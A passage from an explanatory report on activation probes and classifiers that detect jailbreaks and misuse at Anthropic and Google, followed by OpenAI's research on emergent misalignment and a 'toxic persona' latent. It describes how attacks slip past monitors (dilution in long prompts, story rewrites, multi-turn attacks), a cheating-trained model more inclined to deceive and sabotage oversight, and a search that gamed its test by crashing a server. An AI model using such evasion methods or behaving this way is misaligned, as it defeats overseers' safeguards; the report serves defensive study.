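No outside group appears to have repeated the Rakuten test, and an exact repeat would need private messages. Later comparisons on other tasks mostly do not show the same advantage. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes to detect deception by Gemma 2 27B and found that SAE latents and raw activations performed about equally well. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes probes that predict an AI agent's decisions about using tools. Raw activations beat SAE latents on every measure reported for two models, and the researchers kept the SAE only because its latents can be inspected.

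Better training might make SAEs more useful for this kind of work. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) tested a change to the training method that raised the performance of SAE probes on unfamiliar data by 1.5% for one model and 2.4% for another. Probes on the raw activations still performed better.

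## Anthropic's jailbreak detectors built on the model's own activations

Rakuten's side model was small, so running it on every message cost little. Jailbreaks are harder to detect than phone numbers, and Anthropic's first dedicated defence against them was expensive. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two models, one that checks users' prompts and one that checks Claude's answers as Claude writes them. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Anthropic would pay the added cost on every exchange, although hardly any involve weapons.

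### Reusing the model's own computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the computation that classifiers need by reusing work the guarded model already does. They studied only classifiers that check prompts, which make up most of the text a service processes. A prompt classifier reads the same text as the guarded model, so the two can share computation.

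The training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building bioweapons. Many were written in other languages or in cipher, or wrapped in jailbreak templates. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, some disguised in ways absent from training. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers, people Anthropic had recruited to attack an earlier system. Many of the harmless test prompts sounded harmful.

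The researchers tried three linear probes on the model's intermediate activations. The first averages the activations over the whole prompt, which dilutes a short dangerous passage in a long text. The second scores each token and keeps a running average,

aₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·aₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the score of token t, and then takes the highest value of aₜ. If ten tokens in a row score 1 and the other 990 score 0, the plain average of the scores is 0.01, but the running average climbs to 0.999. A single stray token with a score of 1 raises it only to 0.5. The third probe resembles OpenAI's prompted probing, with an added question about biological harm.

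They also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer to answer that question with "harmful" or "not". The copy shares all the earlier layers with the model, but the original last layer still generates the replies, so the classifier can't affect them.

For comparison, the researchers trained separate classifiers from four smaller models, which cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the guarded model. They scored every method with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as 1% to 10%. This version avoids much of the trouble with ordinary AUROC. Anthropic does not disclose the exact costs of its own methods, so the costs in the table are illustrative.

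| Detector | Cost, as a share of the guarded model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Slightly above the 25% classifier |

Retraining up to 16 layers instead of one brought no clear improvement. The one-layer classifier looked no better than much smaller models on prompts like those in training, but it did better on unfamiliar prompts. Cunningham and colleagues think it generalises better because it builds on a larger model.

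The test data came from red-teamers who had attacked other Claude models without access to or knowledge of these detectors. The study therefore didn't test how well a probe works against someone trying to evade it, and the researchers wrote that such a test should come before any real use. They also noted that developers could train small classifiers on far more data, which might narrow the gap.

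### The arithmetic of a cascade

A probe this cheap can serve as the first stage of a cascade even if it is too inaccurate to refuse requests by itself. If the probe costs p per exchange, the classifier behind it costs c, and the probe passes on a fraction f of the traffic, the average cost is

p + f·c

With p close to zero and f at 5%, the average added compute is about 0.05c. A classifier that would add 25% to compute if it ran on every exchange therefore adds about 1.25% on average.

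The overall recall is the probe's recall multiplied by the classifier's recall on the cases it receives. If the probe flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the classifier catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%. The classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, so the operator sets the probe's threshold low. The extra false alarms use some computing time, but the classifier clears most of them before they affect users.

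The result also depends on whether the two stages make the same mistakes. Suppose that the classifier alone would miss 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and that the probe would miss 20. If those 20 are among the 50, the cascade still catches 950, as many as the classifier alone, but if the mistakes are unrelated, it catches only 931. Unrelated mistakes do help with harmless requests, because Claude refuses a request only if both stages flag it. Cunningham and colleagues found that some cascades slightly outperformed their best classifier for this reason, and that using a probe or a retrained layer as the first stage could cut computing costs more than tenfold with little loss in performance. They doubted that these results would hold against determined attackers, who need only find prompts that reliably get past the weaker stage.

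### The January 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system built around such a cascade, aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation used separate classifiers for requests and answers, and further testing showed that this was a weakness because, without the request, an answer can look innocent. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request while Claude is still writing. Red-teamers then found serious jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt, but the change increased computation by another 50%.

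The first attempt to reduce compute used two exchange classifiers in sequence. The first was about a third the size of the main one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the main classifier on all traffic takes c compute, the two-stage system takes c/3 + 0.1c, or about 0.43c, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. Using a probe as the first stage removes nearly all of that stage's compute. Even on a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer needs fewer than a million arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

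The probe is still linear, but it reads the activations of all layers joined into one long vector. Most of the probes in earlier comparisons used a single layer, and here performance got worse as the researchers removed layers. They also had to solve a problem with the labels. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token so that it can stop an answer midway. Two exchanges may share a harmless opening, with only one of them turning harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout that opening.

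Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. They then weight each token's contribution to the training loss by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at token t, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. Suppose that a harmful exchange has scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three points. The weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the probe pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight would fall on the false alarm, and training would push that score down hard. Both changes reduced the share of successful attacks, and the combination worked best.

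The probe let through about 1.4% of attacks in a test on about 7,000 saved exchanges from red-teamers, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It beat the smaller of the two separate classifiers and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's did much better than either alone, and better than averaging the scores of the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, which suggests that activations add information the separate models don't pick up. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the test set, which inflates the combinations' results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

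In the final system, the probe screens every exchange, and the Haiku classifier checks only those the probe flags. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges, so the system used roughly 0.055c of computation, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43c. Anthropic estimates that guarding Claude Opus 4 with the system would require roughly 1% more computation.

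### Refusals and red-team results

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four systems below. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as the answer from a model without safeguards.

| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
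| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses far less compute, but its improvement in refusals depends on which system it is compared with. Anthropic compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of the original 2025 system, a drop of 87%. But Anthropic's more recent version of the two-classifier design refused 0.073% of exchanges, and both the exchange classifier and the cascade of two exchange classifiers refused slightly fewer than the final system. At 0.05%, a service with 10 million exchanges would refuse 5,000, which is less than 1% of the exchanges that the probe passes on.

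The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts, for bounties of up to $35,000. They found one high-risk jailbreak, and none that answered all eight questions in the required detail. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it only weakly suggests that the system is harder to break than its predecessors. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and there would be one or none almost half the time. Even at the first generation's rate, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. Both probabilities assume that the attempts were independent.

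Bounty hunters had also failed to find a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the earlier cascade. Expert testers from outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system has no known jailbreak of this kind, but testers could still find one in the same way.

Anthropic has since deployed a system of this kind. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported in June 2026 that the filters, which use much less compute, had been running since earlier that year. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no universal jailbreak (one that works on most questions in a field) that had become public since it introduced upgraded classifiers in May 2025. Its bounty hunters and outside testers had found some privately, and fixing them took longer than it had hoped.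 Anthropic changed its classifiers several times in that period, so this record isn't due to the probes alone.

Refusals also depend on what the company decides to block. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that new rules and retraining cut these diversions by about 85%. Detectors also work only when they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that disabled the classifiers for contractors for eleven months. Anthropic's later review found no clear misuse.

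### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Anthropic tested its own detectors on its own models. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence from an open model and a different task. The task was to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes read activations from layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

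They trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could recognise too easily. This guards against the probes learning the typical phrasing of harmful requests, as Wang and colleagues' probes had. They tested the probes on six outside collections, including medical notes, mental health posts and conversations in which a model uses software tools.

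The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, comparable to separate monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The attention probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, roughly a million times fewer than the 16 billion needed by an 8-billion-parameter monitor. The larger monitors did better when few false alarms were allowed. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used to make decisions that directly affect users, but that a probe makes a good first stage of monitoring.

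Their cascade passes on the cases the probe is least certain about, rather than the most suspicious ones, and averages the two scores. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter monitor did as well reading only the 40% of conversations selected this way as it did reading all of them. The researchers define "uncertain" as close to the median score, which suits their test data because half of it is high-stakes. In a service where only one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the median request would be ordinary, so an operator would have to choose cases as Anthropic does.

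The probes also improved markedly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where they would be used. GPT-4o labelled the training and test conversations, so the probes may partly have learned to predict its labels rather than whether the stakes were high. However, its labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

### What interpretability contributes

Anthropic writes that its probes build on its interpretability research, and compares their readings to Claude's "gut intuitions". The idea that a simple direction in the activations can represent a meaningful property came from that research, but a probe can work without anyone understanding the direction that training finds. Anthropic's probe applies weights to activations from every layer, uses no SAE latents, and is useful because it catches attacks with little extra computation. Anthropic also argues that attackers will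 find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers, but McKenzie and colleagues warn that targeted attacks can fool probes too.

A probe that nobody understands can also rely on a poor cue. McKenzie and colleagues wrote roughly 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for such faults. In one, a user asked whether it was very wrong to have collected a food delivery through the emergency exit. The probe classified the prompt as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". An attention probe gives every token a score and a weight, so the researchers could also show which words had driven a decision without interpreting the rest of the model.

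## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts that can be about a million tokens long, whereas Anthropic built its probes mainly to stop help with biological and similar weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems the team had when it applied existing probes to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's commercial models, and the extent to which it could fix them. The team's probes read only the prompt, not Gemini's answer.

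Harmful cybersecurity requests look a lot like ordinary work. A company's security staff and the people trying to break in both search its code for vulnerabilities. Google Cloud observed some attackers exploiting this similarity by posing as security researchers, or as students in a hacking competition, to get information that Gemini would otherwise have withheld.

### Why long prompts defeat a probe

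The researchers trained their probes on short prompts because a probe needs the activations at every token, and for prompts of up to a million tokens these don't fit in the memory of the training chips. When the team did train a probe on long prompts, it cost 22 times as much. A probe that learns from short prompts and still works on long ones would therefore be very useful, but the standard designs don't generalize this way.

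The simplest design is a linear probe that averages its scores over all n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation vector at token j, from a layer halfway through the model. Suppose a harmful passage has 40 tokens that each score 3, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average score is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.6, so the probe flags it. If the user pastes the same passage into 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost −1, so the probe misses it.

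An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, so it should work better. The Gemini version first passes each activation through a small neural network, which outputs a shorter vector yⱼ. It then applies the usual attention formula in ten "heads", each with its own directions qₕ for the weights and vₕ for the scores, and adds up their results.

If a single head gives each harmful token 148 times the weight of an ordinary one (q·y is 5 rather than 0), the harmful passage gets 99% of the weight in the short prompt. In the long prompt, the passage's 40 tokens get only 0.7% of the weight because there are 899,960 ordinary tokens.

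| Way of combining the tokens | 100 tokens | 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 2.96 | −0.97 |
| Maximum | 3 | 3 |

The maximum doesn't depend on how much harmless text surrounds the passage. The researchers' MultiMax probe uses this by keeping each head's highest score:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

It takes the maximum after scoring the tokens, so it avoids the trouble that max pooling has with raw activations.

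The maximum also has a problem with length, because each extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above 0 by accident, and these accidents are independent, a harmless prompt has a 0.01% chance of raising an alarm at 100 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000 tokens.

The design the team chose for its further experiments is a compromise. It slides a window of ten tokens along the text, takes an attention-weighted average within each window, and keeps the highest result. For one head, with the inner sums running over the ten tokens that end at t, this is

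score = maxₜ [ Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ) ]

The sliding window comes from McKenzie and colleagues, and the attention weights are new. The harmful passage still scores 3 because some windows lie entirely within it. If a window contains one stray token that scores 3 and nine that score −1, it scores only −0.6 when the weights are equal. The stray token can still cause a false alarm if the probe gives it a very high weight.

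### The test conditions

The training set had 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were multi-turn attacks, meaning conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several messages. The tests covered five kinds of attack:

- short requests for help with an attack, labelled by security experts
- long prompts, with a harmful request placed before, after or among whole collections of code
- multi-turn attacks
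- the short requests again, disguised with publicly known jailbreaks
- the short requests rewritten as stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model

The paper calls the last kind "adaptive red teaming", although the final version doesn't adapt. In an earlier version, the attacking model had ten rounds and was told after each one whether it had got past the monitor. This worked no better than repeating the first round ten times. Rewriting could make a request harmless, so the team checked that Gemini's answer to the rewritten request was at least as harmful as the answer that a Gemini without safety training gave to the original.

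The data also included four kinds of harmless text: ordinary coding prompts, security questions that resemble attacks (such as how a famous data breach happened), multi-turn conversations about security that never become malicious, and coding prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens.

For comparison, the researchers prompted three Gemini models to do the same classification. They also tested a linear probe with the running average that Anthropic had used. The first table gives the percentage of attacks each method missed.

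| Method | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear, running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 |
| Sliding window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
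| AlphaEvolve's design | 9.7 | 4.8 | 32.1 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0 | 13.4 | 20.9 | 10.6 | 33.9 |

The second gives the percentage of harmless texts that each method flagged and an overall error in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks.

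| Method | Ordinary coding | Security questions | Multi-turn security | Long coding | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 1.1 | 11.4 | 8.2 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear, running average | 1.0 | 16.8 | 75.4 | 13.6 | 8.63 |
| Attention | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 0.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 5.35 |
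| Sliding window | 0.7 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 1.2 | 2.64 |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 25.5 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 19.7 | 0.7 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 0.2 | 2.21 |

### What the new designs fixed

The ordinary attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts and raised no false alarms on them, as expected from dilution. The paper says that attention probes flag too many long prompts, but its results show the opposite. MultiMax missed almost none of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82%. The sliding-window probe kept both error rates at about 3% or below without training on long prompts.

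Low miss rates can be misleading. The linear probe with a running average missed the fewest multi-turn attacks in the table, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security, so it was mostly reacting to the subject. That harmless set also seems to contain only 61 conversations, since every percentage in its column is a multiple of 1/61. If so, the gap between 3.3% and 11.5% is the difference between two false alarms and seven.

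The overall error is best read as a rough ranking, because applying the paper's stated weights to its nine error rates gives 3.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the reported 2.04%. The paper also says that one version of the sliding-window probe outperforms all the language models, but its results show an overall error of 2.50% for that probe, worse than both Flash and Pro. Elsewhere, the paper says more fairly that the best probes come close to Flash and Pro and beat Flash Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

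Some of the differences between probes could be luck, since each training run starts from random numbers and produces a slightly different probe. The team trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data. By resampling these runs, they estimated that the sliding-window probe would beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time. It would beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time, so the results give no reason to prefer either one. The choice of design mattered far more than the random start. In typical runs, changing the design lowered the overall error from 6.4% to 2.5%, while picking the best of the 100 runs typically lowered it by another 0.3 percentage points.

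Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data. The results on long prompts are good evidence that design matters. They also show that training data can make up for a less suitable design, since the ordinary attention probe worked once its training included long prompts, though such training takes more compute. Every probe that kept false alarms low still missed more than a fifth of multi-turn attacks. Training on more conversations might help, but the main comparison doesn't show how much, because it includes no probe trained with more conversations or with none.

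A company whose training data already resembles its traffic may not need the new probe designs. The team also tested them on some of the public datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had used, where the training and test texts are alike. The ordinary attention probe did as well as any of the new designs, and its typical AUROC was about 0.03 higher than logistic regression's.

### Jailbreaks still get through

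Every probe and language model missed more than 1% of the known jailbreaks, except a MultiMax variant that missed 0.8%. That variant also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, too many for it to be usable. The sliding-window probe missed 2.4% of the jailbreaks, considerably fewer than Flash or Pro, but it missed 42% of the rewritten requests, twice as many as Flash. The researchers suspect that wrong labels account for some of the errors, but they write that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

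The results also depend on how a company weighs false alarms against missed attacks. In an earlier version of the study, missed attacks counted only a fifth as much. The sliding-window probe then flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 70% of the rewritten requests. The researchers later gave missed attacks more weight because the probes were missing so many.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

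The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash make different mistakes, so the researchers combined them in a cascade. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Anthropic's probe instead passes everything it flags to the next stage.

The best cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and according to the paper's introduction, it also missed fewer attacks. Sending more prompts to Flash than this cascade did made the results worse, because the probe is more reliable than Flash on prompts that get extreme probe scores. Flash was also a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every level of spending.

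However, the error bars are wide and overlap, and the researchers chose the best operating point using the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it is. The paper also says in one place that 8% of prompts reach Flash and in another that about 3% do. If those prompts are of average length, 8% would cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything, so a cost of one fiftieth fits the lower figure better.

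Choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds can give a better trade-off for a fixed budget. The researchers considered this but advise against it for detecting misuse, because an attacker could resubmit the same prompt until it happened to get through.

### Probes that compute more when unsure

A probe can also become its own second stage. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that respond to combinations of activations:

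score = w₀ + w·z + Σᵣ λ₂ᵣ(u₂ᵣ·z)² + Σᵣ λ₃ᵣ(u₃ᵣ·z)³ + …

Here z is the prompt's average activation vector, and each u is a learned direction. The squared terms can capture cases where two entries of z matter only in combination. The researchers train the linear part first and freeze it, then train the squared terms, then the cubed ones, up to the fifth power, so the probe works wherever the calculation stops. If the linear part gives a 97% probability of harm, the monitor can stop there. If it gives 60%, the monitor adds the squared terms and checks again.

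They tested this on WildGuardMix, a public collection with about 87,000 training prompts, many of them written to deceive a classifier. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for four open models.

| Model | Linear probe | All five powers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

Stopping early often gave about the same accuracy as the full calculation and took only slightly more computation than a linear probe. The improvement over the linear probe was at most 1.4 points overall, though it reached 10% for some categories of harmful prompt on some models. The drop from validation data to test data was far larger. On Gemma, the full probe fell from 98.3 to 88.9, so unfamiliar prompts seem to be a much bigger problem than the choice of formula.

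Stopping early also saves less computation than it would if the second stage were a language model. For a vector of 5,000 numbers, all five powers need about 1.3 million multiplications per prompt, while a model like Gemma 3 27B needs billions for each token, so a company could run the full version every time. Oldfield and colleagues suggest adding a language model as a final stage, in which case stopping early would save more. Because the probe uses an average over all tokens, a long prompt would dilute a harmful passage, just as it does for the plain linear probe.

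The researchers present the formula as easier to interpret than a neural network because it shows how much each pair of numbers contributed to a decision. For a prompt asking how to build a nuclear bomb, the most influential pairs each added about 0.005 to a total of 18.11. They concede that such explanations don't mean much to a person, and propose trying the same formula on SAE latents.

### An automated search for probes

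Google DeepMind also used AI to design probes. In its AlphaEvolve system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become examples for the next round. The researchers started the system with an ordinary attention probe, and it produced and tested about 2,500 designs.

Early in the run, AlphaEvolve found MultiMax by itself, with learned weights for the heads. The final design lets the network scale each head's values up or down, then takes both the highest and the lowest. According to Kramár and colleagues, the search closed about half the gap between the attention probe and perfect performance. But in the main comparison, the overall error fell from 3.53% to 2.53%, less than a third of the way to zero. The researchers think the search partly selected designs that had scored well by luck on a noisy test. The search also had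 some long prompts for scoring its designs, which the hand-made designs did not have.

The team also used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for rewriting harmful requests, which raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 26%. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes made the rewritten prompts so long that the server crashed, and the test counted the missing answer as a success. The researchers corrected the test, and they report that such surprises were common. People therefore still need to check what this kind of search is optimising.

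### In service

Google has deployed probes that detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini, and the researchers write that their findings informed this work. The error rates above come from test sets, in which attacks are far more common than in real traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack and the rest were ordinary coding requests, only about 1.3% of the sliding-window probe's flags would be correct, so a flag from this probe alone would hardly justify refusing a request.

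Google's current safeguards protect newer models, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses how much cybersecurity misuse they cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks. Google also spares some legitimate users from false alarms. It released Gemini 4 Argon first to a select group of cyber defenders, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that they get the model without its guardrails. Vetting depends on who the user is, which a probe can't determine from a prompt that either a defender or an attacker could have written.

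## OpenAI's misaligned-persona feature and its probes on AI agents

Anthropic and Google built their probes to catch people who misuse a model. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, notes that neither company's system addresses misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself. Probes for misalignment are harder to train. A developer can generate thousands of requests for help with weapons, but it has few examples of its own model misbehaving and may not know what the misbehaviour will look like.

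In 2025, OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find what changes inside a model when it becomes misaligned. By October 2026, OpenAI was running probes on its own AI agents.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a little bad training can make a model behave worse in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, all answered with code that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Models trained this way sometimes write fantasies about ruling the world or name Hitler as a dinner guest.

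Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that emergent misalignment isn't limited to models trained on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. After training on incorrect advice about cars, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Training on the correct answers had no such effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and the training had much the same effect on a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

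The researchers measured misalignment with 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of the worst ones for each model by hand.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. The score rewarded wrong answers. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they suspect that the training drew on something the model had already learned. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of these models.

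### How OpenAI found the toxic persona latent

To look for that something, the researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training. They then compared the model before and after the bad fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on the 44 prompts and calculated how much each latent's average activity had risen.
2. They ranked the latents by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
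3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate by adding the latent's decoder vector at every token. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of the answers incoherent.
4. They subtracted the same vectors in the misaligned models to see whether the bad behaviour would fade, and read the passages on which each latent fired most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" latent, ranked tenth. It fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its vector made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Many of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

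These latents have different effects. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal suggestions but didn't increase factual errors, while a satire latent did cause factual errors.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, some of them nasty, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones because they make such advice more likely. Those characters' other habits then appear in unrelated conversations. The steering results support this explanation better than a correlation would, since the researchers could increase the misaligned behaviour in a normal model and reduce it in a misaligned one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites later work that traces the relevant directions back to the original training, as the explanation predicts.

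### Telling bad models from good ones

The rise in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the normal ones in every field the researchers tested. Averaging the most relevant latents over one prompt was enough to tell the two groups apart.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had ranked the latents using nine of the same misaligned models. But the latent also identified the models trained on subtly wrong answers, which the ranking didn't use. It is also unclear how much the SAE helps to separate the models. Wang and colleagues write that their research progressed faster with SAEs than with simpler methods, but this doesn't compare the methods as detectors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Soligo and colleagues found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly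 the same direction in their activations. A plain direction might therefore separate the models as well as the SAE latent does.

The researchers also asked whether the latent could give early warning. They kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad examples. Misalignment showed up on the 44 prompts when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. The latent's activity had already risen substantially when 5% of the examples were bad.

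A developer could use that to detect a problem in the training data. It is less clear whether it also indicates a problem with the model, since the models trained on 5% bad data scored zero for misalignment. A threshold low enough to catch them would flag models that behaved normally on the test.

Another result is better evidence that the toxic persona latent can warn of a problem the standard test misses. The researchers trained a model to cheat on coding tasks, and it too scored zero on the test's 44 prompts. But the latent was more active than before the training, and in separate tests the model proved more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

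This kind of misalignment is easy to fix once a developer knows about it. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, almost eliminated the misalignment. The same number of steps on correct health advice left a misalignment score of 0.5%.

Finding a problem that nobody has noticed is harder. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking without the 44 prompts, using only the text of the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. A person reading 100 descriptions might well notice "toxic persona". But the steering step needs a known behaviour to measure, and the researchers don't know how it would work without one. They also say their case was fairly easy because the behaviour was common and simple to grade, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the persona was likely to be among the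 largest changes. Anthropic's audits of models with hidden problems are a stricter test.

### Which latents caused the answer

A latent can become much more active after training without contributing to the bad answers. Ranking by activity could therefore fill the list of candidates with irrelevant latents and leave out one that matters. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead tried to rank latents by their effect on a particular answer.

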